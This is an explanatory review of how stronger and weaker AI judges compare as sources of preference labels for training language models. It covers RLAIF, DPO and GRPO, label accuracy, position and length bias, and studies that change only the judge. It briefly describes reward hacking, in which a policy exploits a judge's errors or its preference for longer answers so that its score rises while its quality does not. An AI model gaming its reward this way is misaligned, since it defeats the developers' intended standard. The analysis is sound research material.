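# Stronger and weaker AI judges as sources of preference labels for training language models

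## Judges, preference labels and the ways a model learns from them

A large language model first learns by predicting text from a very large collection. This gives it broad knowledge but does not make it reliably good at answering questions, so developers then shape its responses through post-training. Much of post-training relies on preference labels. Each label records which of two answers to the same prompt is better. When people supply the labels, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method's roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

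Human labellers are slow and expensive, and a language model can replace them. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Reinforcement learning that uses AI labels is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced it at the AI company Anthropic in *Constitutional AI*. They had a model compare pairs of answers to harmful prompts against a short list of written principles. They then trained on a mix of its 182,831 verdicts on harmlessness and 135,296 human verdicts on helpfulness.

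The most capable model available is the obvious choice for producing AI preference labels, since better verdicts should lead to a better trained model. How much a stronger judge helps is hard to determine, partly because "AI feedback" covers several quite different procedures.

### Who does what

The *policy* is the language model being trained. The *judge* is the AI model that compares or scores the policy's answers; some authors call it a "critic" or "labeler". A *teacher* writes answers for the policy to imitate. An *evaluator*, which may be a person or a model, compares the policies after training.

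One model can fill several of these roles. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) used OpenAI's GPT-4 as teacher, judge and evaluator. They matched the evaluator to the judge, including the prompt, so that the same standard applied in training and testing. Their win rates therefore measure how closely a policy fits GPT-4's preferences. Lee and colleagues used human evaluators, so their win rates measure what human raters prefer.

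"Stronger" and "weaker" compare judges with each other, not with the policy. A small judge can be the weaker of two and still match or far exceed the policy it helps to train.

Getting a label takes one or two calls to the judge. Lee and colleagues gave the judge instructions, the prompt and both answers, then read off the probabilities it assigned to "1" and "2" as the next token. Probabilities such as 0.6 and 0.4 form a soft label, which can be rounded to 1 and 0 to make a hard label. Because the order of the answers can sway a judge, they ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results. Label accuracy is the share of hard labels that agree with a reference, which may be human labels or the verdicts of a designated model. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, as its "gold-standard"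 judge and treats its verdicts as correct within the experiment.

### Turning labels into a reward

Developers usually apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to the pretrained model before preference training, teaching it to reproduce given answers word by word. They then sample pairs of answers, typically from the fine-tuned model, and pass them to the judge.

A hard label records which answer won and not by how much. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of choice, supplies the missing scale. It assumes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden numerical quality $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the gap between them:

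$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. If two answers have qualities 2 and 1, the better one wins with probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. Qualities of 102 and 101 would give the same probability.

A reward model is a network that estimates $r$. Developers often build it from the fine-tuned language model by adding a layer that outputs a single number. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the usual loss, where $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the other:

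$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

With scores of 2 and 1, the loss is 0.31 for a label that agrees with the scores and 1.31 for a label that contradicts them. Training lowers the loss, so a wrong label pulls the two scores together and, with enough repetition, reverses their order. A soft label of 0.6 against 0.4 gives the lowest loss when the scores differ by about 0.4, so a reward model trained on it learns to give the two answers similar scores.

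### Training the policy

The policy's task is to write answers that earn a high reward without straying too far from where it began:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy $\pi$'s answers. The second penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the fine-tuned model that training starts from. The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only near the kind of answers it learned from, and without a penalty the policy may collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

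This objective has an exact solution. The best policy takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescales so that the total is one. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to produce the two answers from before, whose rewards differ by one point. At $\beta = 1$, the best policy produces the higher-reward answer 2.7 times as often as the other. At $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio is about 22,000 to one. A small $\beta$ therefore makes the policy almost always choose the higher-reward answer, even when the difference in reward is modest and whether or not it is correct. Some recent work drops the penalty altogether. Liu and colleagues set $\beta$ to zero after seeing no benefit from the penalty.

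Nobody can compute the exact solution directly, because the rescaling step runs over every possible answer. The traditional way round this is reinforcement learning: the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the well-scored answers more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, avoids the loop with some algebra. Solving the formula for the reward gives

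$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the troublesome rescaling factor. It depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both answers in a pair, and since the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between rewards, it cancels. Putting what remains into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the policy itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

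The policy now serves as its own reward model. At the first step it equals the reference model, so both logarithms are zero and the loss on every pair is 0.69. Each update then raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other. The largest updates come from pairs that the policy currently ranks against the label, and these can easily include mislabelled pairs.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics, keeps the reinforcement learning loop but uses fewer computing resources. Older algorithms train an extra network to predict the reward, then compare each answer's reward with that prediction. GRPO instead compares it with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. The policy generates the group, which had 64 answers in the original work, and the reward model or judge scores each one.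 The algorithm then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 4, 6, 6 and 8 become −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. Training makes the last answer more likely and the first less likely, and the middle two have no effect.

A judge that adds two points to every answer therefore trains exactly the same policy as one that doesn't. The division also magnifies small differences. In a group with scores of 6.0, 6.0, 6.0 and 6.1, the last answer ends up at +1.7, a bigger push than the answer scored 8 received, even if the extra tenth of a point was noise.

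### Three routes from judge to policy

In the oldest method, the judge labels a fixed set of pairs, a reward model learns from the labels, and the reward model supplies the scores during reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues used this method. The judge finishes labeling before reinforcement learning begins, so even a very large judge may be affordable. The drawback is that the reward model becomes outdated, because it learned from answers the policy wrote at the start, and the policy's answers grow less like those as training continues. Developers can periodically retrain the reward model on new answers, but that is slow.

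DPO trains the policy directly on the judge's labels, without a reward model. Sharma and colleagues did this with labels from GPT-4 and from Anthropic's Claude. More recently, *OffSeeker* (2026) used DPO to train agents for long research tasks because live reinforcement learning is expensive. The agent attempts each task several times, and a powerful language model scores the attempts for logic, factual correctness and overall quality. Pairing the two best attempts with the two worst gives up to four preference pairs per task, and about 21,000 in total.

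In the remaining route, the judge scores each answer the policy writes during training, and that score is the reward. Nothing goes stale in the sense above, because the judge never depended on the early policy's answers. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), for instance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 checks every answer against a written set of rules while gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, trains for 60 steps of GRPO. Live judges usually score each answer separately instead of comparing answers in pairs. Scoring a group of eight answers takes eight verdicts, while comparing every pair would take 28. To get finer distinctions than whole numbers allow, Liu and colleagues average the possible scores from 0 to 9, weighted by the probability the judge gives each, so a judge split evenly between 6 and 7 returns 6.5.

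A live judge adds to the computing power that training requires. Liu and colleagues reserved four nodes of eight processors each for their reasoning judges, which had at most 8 billion parameters, and the same number for training the policy. A full run took about 120 hours.

Some methods combine these routes. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes online AI feedback, in which the current policy writes two new answers at each step, a judge picks one, and the DPO loss is used to update the policy on that choice. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) places such methods midway between training on fixed preference data and full reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues combined distillation with live scoring. They used gpt-oss-120b to label about 164,000 examples, trained smaller models to judge from those labels, and then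 used the smaller models to score the policy's answers during GRPO.

### Two readings of the question

Training on a stronger judge's labels is usually a form of RLAIF, although people sometimes present the two as alternatives. Sharma and colleagues use the name for DPO on GPT-4's or Claude's labels. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies it to both the distilled reward model and the judge that gives rewards directly. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) treats online AI feedback as closely related, differing mainly in its use of freshly written answers.

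The muddled framing combines two sensible questions. The first is whether the policy improves when a researcher swaps one judge for another and keeps the rest of the pipeline the same. The second is how training on a fixed collection of labels from a strong judge compares with live reinforcement learning using a weaker one. A developer with a limited budget may well face that second choice, since a strong judge that is affordable for one pass over a dataset may be far too expensive to use on every answer in a long training run.

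Most experiments change only the judge. Few isolate the choice between strong fixed labels and a weak live judge, which is hard to do because the judge's strength, the freshness of the answers and often the training algorithm all change together. The closest test is in the Google study by Lee and colleagues. Human raters preferred the policy trained with a small live judge to its fine-tuned starting point 74% of the time, compared with 71% for the policy trained on a large judge's distilled labels, but they did not compare the two policies directly.

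Other work keeps the judge the same and changes only when it scores responses. *CroCo* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on Danish tasks, using one reward model either to label responses before training or to score them live during training. With fixed labels, the average score rose by about 0.6 and stayed there, while with live scoring it never moved more than 0.2 from the baseline. The paper proposes that live scoring creates a feedback loop, in which the policy shifts toward whatever features the reward model overrates. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) also uses one weak judge both offline and online.

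By contrast, *DeepSeekMath* reports that fine-tuning on correct solutions sampled from the current policy clearly beat fine-tuning on correct solutions sampled once from the starting model. The advantage appeared late in training, when the two models had drifted apart. A simple check of the final answer determined which solutions were correct. Fresh solutions may have helped because such a check has fewer flaws for the policy to exploit than a learned reward model. None of these comparisons varies the judge's strength, so they inform but do not settle the choice between strong labels and a weak live judge.

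### The case for the stronger judge

The argument for a stronger judge looks like a single step, but it has five premises:

1. The stronger judge's labels are more accurate.
2. More accurate labels give a better reward, one that ranks new answers more nearly as the intended standard would.
3. A better reward gives a better policy.
4. Labelling is a good use of the stronger model.
5. The policy does not exploit what errors remain.

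Lee and colleagues state much of this as a hypothesis. They suggest that larger judges may produce better labels, and they expect labels that agree more closely with people to produce better policies. That expectation combines the second and third premises, which are hard to separate in DPO anyway because the policy contains its own reward. When a live judge scores the policy's outputs during training, the score is the reward and there are no labels to learn from, so the second premise does not apply. The first premise then concerns how accurately the judge scores those outputs.

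A model capable enough to judge answers well can often write good ones, which the policy could imitate instead of learning from preference labels. Sharma and colleagues make this argument and add that comparing two answers can take more compute than writing one, because the judge has to read both. So even if a stronger judge beats a weaker one, writing answers for the policy to imitate might be a better use of the stronger model.

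The last premise differs in kind from the first three. Label accuracy is an average over a fixed set of answers, but training moves the policy towards the answers that score highest, which can include ones the judge gets wrong. Researchers call it reward hacking when the training score rises while quality by the intended standard stalls or falls. A judge that makes fewer errors on the fixed set could still make one that the policy easily learns to exploit.

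## How accurate the labels of stronger and weaker judges are

Researchers can test the first premise without training a model, by using pairs of answers that people have already compared. Lee and colleagues measured label accuracy in this way for three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 model, using summaries of Reddit posts. The extra-small model agreed with the human label 62.7% of the time, the small model 73.8% and the large model 78.0%. Random guessing would agree 50% of the time. The first increase in size raised agreement by about 11 points, and the second by only about 4.

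### Answer order

Position bias may explain much of the smallest model's lower accuracy. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of the two summaries, the extra-small model chose the same position both times for 56% of pairs, nearly always the second. The small model did so for 21% of pairs and the large one for 18%. Averaging the two orders cancels the bias but often leaves a near tie. If the models were right on only half of those pairs, the extra-small model was right on about 79% of the rest, compared with 80% for the small model and 84% for the large one. This assumption is rough, and the pairs that a weak judge answers consistently are probably easier, but the estimate suggests that the smallest judge's main problem was failing to give a usable verdict on about half the pairs.

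Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, found something similar with judges that compared school texts for readability. Google's Gemma-3-4B gave the same verdict on only 22% of pairs when the two texts were swapped, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano did so on 78%. Yet the rankings built from their verdicts matched the teachers' ranking about equally well, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69. Gemma was least consistent on pairs that the teachers had placed close together.

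### Prompts and reasoning

A bad prompt can lower a judge's accuracy more than switching to a smaller model does. PaLM 2 Large reached 76.1% when Lee and colleagues just asked which summary was better, and 78.0% when they added detailed criteria and had it reason before answering. With the detailed criteria, eight worked examples and no reasoning, its accuracy fell to 69.8%, below the small model's 73.8%. Accuracy also varied by task. With its best prompts, the large model reached only 69.1% on helpful dialogue and 72.1% on harmless dialogue.

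Judges also do better when they see both answers together. In *The Fellowship of the LLMs*, Arif, Farid and colleagues (2024) measured judges' agreement with people by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.37 when it compared answers directly but 0.25 when it rated each one separately. Meta's far smaller Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.27 with direct comparison. A live judge that rates answers one at a time may therefore lose as much accuracy as a larger model would add.

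Reasoning before the verdict added at most a point or two in Lee and colleagues' experiments, but its effect on newer models varies widely. *SLMJury* (2026) limited small judges to either 10 tokens, too few to reason, or 8,192. With the higher limit, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B gained 5 to 23 points on general tasks and lost 1 to 6 on mathematics, where the best judges already scored above 90% with a brief verdict. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, found that lowering the reasoning effort of ten recent models barely changed their accuracy, but those judges were given the correct answer and so had little to work out.

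### Human disagreement as a ceiling

In the dataset of summaries that Lee and colleagues used, two annotators agree on which summary is better in an estimated 73–77% of pairs. The large model agreed with the annotator on 78%, but comparing these figures makes the model look better relative to people than it is. Lee and colleagues tested it only on pairs where the annotator had been highly confident, and two people would presumably agree on more than 77% of those.

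A noisy reference also makes judges look more alike than they are. Suppose each human label matches the answer that most people would choose with probability $h$, and that the judge's errors are independent of the annotator's. A judge with true accuracy $a$ agrees with the label when both are right or both are wrong:

$$\text{measured accuracy} = ah + (1-a)(1-h) = (1-h) + (2h-1)a$$

Two annotators who are each right with probability $h$ agree with probability $h^2 + (1-h)^2$, so 75% agreement implies that $h$ is about 85%. A perfect judge would then score only 85%, and measured differences between judges would be 0.71 times the true ones. The measured gap of 15 points between the extra-small and large PaLM models would correspond to a true gap of about 22. The correction for Lee and colleagues' filtered pairs is smaller but in the same direction. A judge that shares the annotators' habits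 can also score above 85% without being any better.

Agreement is similarly limited on expert work. In *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks, experts took over an hour per comparison. An automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time.

### Current judges on hard comparisons

Benchmarks with a known right answer avoid the human ceiling. JudgeBench, for example, pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one on difficult questions in mathematics, reasoning, coding and general knowledge. In May 2025, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) put the best reward model at just 64.3%. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested current judges on it in November 2026, and ran some of them on human preferences from another benchmark, MT-Bench:

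| Judge | JudgeBench: one correct answer | MT-Bench: human preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 65.6% | 81.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 70.1% | 82.6% |
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 84.4% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, with reasoning | 84.0% | – |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 93.1% | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 94.7% | – |

Without reasoning, Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-5.6 are 19 points apart on JudgeBench but less than 2 points apart on MT-Bench, a difference that could be chance with only 313 pairs. A developer who compared judges only on human preferences like those in MT-Bench might conclude that Qwen3.5-4B was good enough and miss how often it prefers wrong answers to hard questions.

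Reasoning closes most of that gap. With reasoning, the 4-billion-parameter model is as accurate as GPT-5.6 without it, but takes a median of nearly two minutes per verdict on a laptop. This gain in accuracy does not establish whether reasoning judges also make better trainers.

Parameter count has become a poor guide to which judge is stronger when the models come from different generations. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) compared candidate judges for labelling the open model's training pairs. Qwen3.6-27B scored 84.0% on JudgeBench, while an older Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters scored 77.5%. Within one generation, larger models are still more accurate. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on pairs from 17 datasets, and Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters had average accuracies of 63.8%, 66.7% and 70.8%.

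### Small judges trained on human labels

Most of the judges above were general-purpose models that followed a prompt. Size matters much less in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, which first trained its judges on human preference labels. Accuracy against human labels rose only slowly with size:

| Parameters of the Qwen2.5 judge | Average | Summaries | Helpful dialogue | Harmless dialogue |
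|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 62.5% | 60.7% | 63.2% | 63.5% |
| 1.5 billion | 63.9% | 61.0% | 64.7% | 65.9% |
| 3 billion | 64.5% | 61.6% | 65.3% | 66.6% |
| 7 billion | 65.7% | 62.9% | 67.2% | 67.1% |

The larger judge had fourteen times as many parameters as the smaller one and was 3.2 percentage points more accurate. An even smaller judge, with 125 million parameters, gained 4.4 points from more human labels. Its accuracy rose from 60.4% to 64.8% when it was trained on 30% of the data instead of 10%, but it gained little from more data than that.

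The paper suggests that choosing between two answers is simple enough for a small model. Two other explanations seem at least as plausible. One is that these judges score each answer separately, so they cannot have the position bias that hurt the smallest PaLM model. The other is that noise in the human labels makes the differences between judges look smaller, and the labels here still included pairs that annotators were unsure about.

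Training on preferences can also outweigh a large difference in general capability. Lee and colleagues trained a reward model from PaLM 2 Extra-Small on human labels, and it predicted held-out human choices between summaries 79.3% of the time. The same base model scored 62.7% as a prompted judge, although the test sets differed. On *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), where the judge must find the best of four answers, a reward model with 8 billion parameters scored 84.1%, compared with 79.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 76.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

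### What random errors cost

The effect of a judge's lower accuracy depends on the kind of errors it makes. Random errors are the easiest to handle, because extra labels can make up for them.

Suppose a reward model has to learn whether some feature, such as a worked example, makes answers better. Count a label as +1 if it favours the answer with the feature and −1 if it favours the other. Correct labels would average $m$, a small positive number. A judge with accuracy $a$ that errs at random reports the correct label with probability $a$ and the opposite with probability $1-a$, so its labels average

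$$a\,m + (1-a)(-m) = (2a-1)\,m$$

The signal shrinks by a factor of $2a-1$, while the noise stays about the same. Each label is still +1 or −1, so the average of $n$ labels has a standard error of roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore about $(2a-1)\,m\sqrt{n}$, and keeping it constant requires

$$n \propto \frac{1}{(2a-1)^2}$$

The value of $2a-1$ is 0.56 for a judge that is right 78% of the time and 0.254 for one that is right 62.7% of the time, so the weaker judge needs $(0.56/0.254)^2$, or about 4.9, times as many labels. If 55% of correct labels favour the feature, $m$ is 0.1. Detecting it at two standard errors takes 400 perfect labels, or about 1,280 from the stronger judge, or about 6,200 from the weaker one. The small PaLM model, at 73.8%, needs only 1.4 times as many labels as the large one.

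On these terms, the extra-small model is the cheaper source of the same information if it costs less than a fifth as much per label and there are enough pairs to label. Some training methods, such as Robust DPO, a variant for noisy labels, rely on this kind of reasoning. Robust DPO takes an assumed error rate $\varepsilon$ and reweights the loss so that random flips cancel out on average. Its weights contain the factor $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which equals $1/(2a-1)$, and they grow without limit as accuracy approaches 50%.

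### Errors that more labels do not remove

The derivation assumes that every pair has the same chance of a wrong label, but real judges repeat the same kinds of mistake. If a judge favours a feature for its own sake, its labels average $(2a-1)m + b$, where $b$ is the bias. More labels shrink the standard error but do not change $b$. If $b$ is negative and larger in magnitude than $(2a-1)m$, more labels make the reward model more likely to learn the wrong preference.

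Two equally accurate judges can train very different reward models. For example, two judges might each be right on 80% of pairs, but one errs at random and the other favors longer answers. The second judge is right on 95% of pairs when the better answer is longer and 65% when it is shorter, with both cases equally common. From the first judge's labels, a Bradley-Terry reward model that tracks quality and length learns to give the better answer 1.39 more points and to ignore length. From the second judge's labels, it learns to give 1.78 points for quality and 1.16 for length. A million more labels from the second judge would make the 1.16 estimate more precise, but the policy would still have a reason to write longer answers.

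Asking the same judge repeatedly shows that its errors are far from random. Lee and colleagues sampled 16 verdicts with reasoning for each pair from PaLM 2 Large and averaged them. Accuracy fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on how random the sampling was, and 16 samples did about as well as 4, whereas independent errors would have averaged out. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) had six models judge which of two medical exam questions was harder. Most had nearly reached their best performance after 10 to 15 comparisons per question, and further comparisons did not make up for a weaker judge.

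Current models still favour long, or at least elaborate, answers, though the bias can be smaller in stronger judges. On a benchmark that varies the style of right and wrong answers, Subramanian found that GPT-5.6 without reasoning lost 11 points of accuracy when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one, while most of the smaller, specialised judges lost between 15 and 33.

Overall accuracy can hide such differences. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that detailed prompts barely changed accuracy but cut by 29 percentage points the share of errors in which a judge accepted a wrong answer. Switching models changed that share by up to 56 points. In a simulation by Brocai and Becker, judges that each agreed with people on 60% of pairs produced rankings of very different quality. Errors distorted the ranking when a pair had a clear winner but did little harm when the pair was close.

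Some systematic errors are regular enough to correct with a few hundred reference labels. Cao and colleagues asked 21 judges to compare answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity and correctness, and estimated how much weight each judge gave them. Each judge's weights were nearly the same when estimated on a different half of the data, but they varied considerably between judges. What counted as an error also depended on the dataset, because one dataset's labels favoured wordier answers and another's favoured shorter ones. Cao and colleagues then refitted the weights to each dataset without changing the judges. With 256 reference labels per dataset, this raised the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 judge from 63.8% to 67.8%, a percentage point above the unadjusted 9-billion-parameter model.

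## Experiments that change only the judge

More accurate labels are worth paying for only if they produce a better policy. The direct test is to train the same policy on the same prompts several times, changing only the judge. Few researchers have done this, because each judge needs its own training run.

### A large and a small PaLM 2 judge

Lee and colleagues ran one of the earliest tests. Their policy was PaLM 2 Extra-Small, fine-tuned to summarise Reddit posts. The reward model was the same size and learned from a judge's labels on a dataset of 92,000 comparisons. The judge was PaLM 2 Large in one run and PaLM 2 Extra-Small, the same size as the policy, in the other. Human raters then ranked summaries from several policies, with no ties allowed.

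The raters preferred the large judge's policy to the fine-tuned starting model 71% of the time, and preferred the small judge's policy to that model 68% of the time. The difference had a p-value of 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. That implies a 95% interval from about zero to six points in the large judge's favour, which is consistent with either a modest benefit or none.

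Summary length accounts for part of both win rates. The large judge's policy wrote summaries averaging 164 characters, compared with 132 for the starting model, and raters tend to prefer longer summaries. When Lee and colleagues estimated the win rates for summaries of equal length, both policies had a win rate of 59%.

This is a surprisingly small gain from labels that were 15 points more accurate. About half of the difference in accuracy had disappeared once the reward models were trained. The model trained on the large judge's labels predicted held-out human choices 74.2% of the time, and the one trained on the small judge's labels did so 66.4% of the time. The second figure is higher than the 62.7% accuracy of the small judge's own labels, although the test pairs were different. This is probably because many of the small judge's errors came from position bias, which left near ties that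 have little effect on a reward model.

The way Lee and colleagues chose the final policies may have narrowed the gap further. They took four high-reward checkpoints from each run, had an off-the-shelf language model compare the checkpoints' summaries with the starting model's, and read about a dozen examples themselves before picking one. The small judge's final policy therefore also reflected the judgments of another model and the researchers.

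### A better prompt for the same judge

In the same paper, a much smaller difference in accuracy seems to matter more. Lee and colleagues trained two policies on labels from PaLM 2 Large, changing only the judge's prompt. The labels were 76.1% accurate with the simple prompt and 78.0% accurate with the detailed prompt with reasoning. Raters preferred the policy trained on the more accurate labels in 59% of direct comparisons, or 55% after the correction for length.

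The two results seem to conflict partly because they use different measures. The two prompts' policies won 63% and 67% of the time against the starting model, and that four-point difference corresponded to a 59–41 split when raters compared the policies directly. Lee and colleagues published no direct comparison between the large and small judges' policies, but their three-point difference might have corresponded to a similar split.

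The results are also quite noisy. The recipe with the large judge and the detailed prompt appears in both experiments, and it beat the starting model 71% of the time in one and 67% in the other. That four-point difference is larger than the difference between the two sizes of judge. After the correction for length, the recipe won 59% of the time in the first experiment and 63% in the second.

It also isn't clear that the better prompt worked because its labels were more accurate. The reward model trained on the simple prompt's labels matched held-out human choices more often, at 77.9% against 74.2%, yet it produced the worse policy. The detailed prompt included instructions to consider coherence, factual accuracy and coverage, which could have changed what the policy learned without much changing how often the judge agreed with the annotators. Lee and colleagues warn that two policies are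 too few for a firm conclusion, and the experiment is better evidence that prompts matter than that a two-point difference in judge accuracy matters.

### Five judges for Tülu 3

A broader comparison comes from *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), which describes how the Allen Institute for AI built a family of open models. To make preference data, the researchers sampled answers to each prompt from four models in a varied pool, which for some prompts included their own fine-tuned model. GPT-4o then rated every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average was preferred, and a randomly chosen answer with a lower average was rejected. The researchers trained the policy on these pairs using a version of DPO that adjusts for length.

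To choose the judge, they had five models rate the same answers to 10,000 prompts and trained a policy on each set of labels. The average covers 12 benchmarks, three of which are shown separately here:

| Judge | Average | Knowledge (MMLU) | Instruction-following (IFEval) | Chat (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.3 | 64.8 | 60.4 | 20.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.2 | 64.8 | 59.0 | 21.5 |
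| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.0 | 64.6 | 59.9 | 20.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 56.9 | 64.4 | 60.1 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.6 | 64.3 | 58.2 | 18.6 |

The averages span only 0.7 points. The larger judge did better within each model family, but a developer could reasonably ignore differences this small. Lambert and colleagues chose GPT-4o partly because it was cheap, fast and easy to use.

Whether 0.7 points is small depends on how much the labels improved the model, but the comparison doesn't include the model's score before preference training. Lambert and colleagues tuned their training algorithm using an early fine-tuned checkpoint that averaged 55.7. If the judge comparison started from the same checkpoint, which is plausible but not stated, then labels from GPT-4o, the best judge, raised the average by 1.6 points, nearly twice the 0.9 points gained with labels from Llama 3.1 70B, the worst.

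They also give only one score per judge, which doesn't show how much the score would change if they trained the same policy again. The closest guide is their repeated runs of supervised fine-tuning. Five random seeds for the 8-billion-parameter model gave averages between 59.8 and 60.1, while three seeds for the 70-billion-parameter model gave averages between 70.0 and 72.6. The gap between the top and bottom judges is probably real if preference training is as stable as the 8-billion-parameter runs, but the ranking is meaningless if it varies as much as the 70-billion-parameter runs. Training settings mattered more than the judge did. In one of their tuning experiments, training for one pass over the data instead of three raised the average from 53.4 to 57.3.

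### Judges that are better at judging

A model can be the stronger judge without being the more capable model overall. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to compare answers, using GPT-4o's correct verdicts as examples. The resulting judge, RISE, scored 92.7% on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs with a known better answer, compared with 86.7% for GPT-4o.

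They then used both judges to train an in-house policy. The policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the judge picked the two best and two worst through a knockout tournament. These became training pairs for DPO. On AlignBench, a Chinese chat benchmark scored out of 10, the policy averaged 7.20 before training, 7.40 after training with GPT-4o as the judge, and 7.60 with RISE. On these figures, the better judge doubled the improvement. GPT-4o also scored the benchmark answers, so any bias toward the policy trained on its own labels should have worked against RISE.

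However, each reported average is lower than the scores for both of the benchmark's parts, language and reasoning, which no weighting of the two could produce. A simple mean of the parts gives 7.51 before training, 7.82 with GPT-4o and 7.88 with RISE. The order is the same, but RISE's advantage shrinks from 0.20 to less than 0.07, which is too small to mean much with only one run per judge.

Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, compared six judges that differed much more in accuracy. They were training a model to write critiques, so their experiment is only indirect evidence about policies that answer questions. The model, Llama 3 8B, wrote several critiques of an answer, and another model revised the answer in response to each one. A judge then compared the revisions with the original, and a critique earned a higher reward the more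 often its revisions won. After training, GPT-4 measured how often a revision beat the original answer:

| Judge during training | RewardBench accuracy | Revisions preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 75.8% |
| PairRM | 54.2% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, judging for itself | 69.7% | 82.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.6% | 84.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86.1% | 84.3% |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | 89.3% | 83.9% |
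| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 90.1% | 83.6% |

PairRM, a small ranking model that was barely better than chance on RewardBench, achieved only about a fifth of the gain that GPT-4o did. Llama 3 8B achieved about three quarters of it with its own verdicts. Above that level, accuracy made no visible difference, and the two most accurate judges finished slightly behind GPT-4o. (Skywork's result may be even lower, since its scores on the five separate tasks average 81.5%, not the 83.9% in the table.)

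It looks as if the judge must be reasonably good, but improving it beyond that threshold helps little. One likely reason is that each critique's reward was the average of ten verdicts, from five revisions each judged in both orders, so occasional mistakes largely cancelled out. GPT-4 was also the evaluator, which may have favoured GPT-4o's critic.

### Judges that score answers during training

The experiments described so far trained on stored verdicts. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) varied which judge scored answers during training, and they repeated their runs. They trained two small policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B, with GRPO on open-ended questions in medicine and science. Each question had a weighted list of criteria. The policy wrote eight answers, the judge decided which criteria each answer met, and the reward was the weighted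 share of criteria met.

The judge was either Qwen2.5-3B or gpt-oss-20b, so even the smaller judge was larger than the policies. A third model, gpt-oss-120b, graded the trained policies on two medical and two science tests. With two policies and four tests, every way of asking for verdicts gives eight comparisons between the judges. The advantages below are averages of the reported scores, on a scale of 0 to 100:

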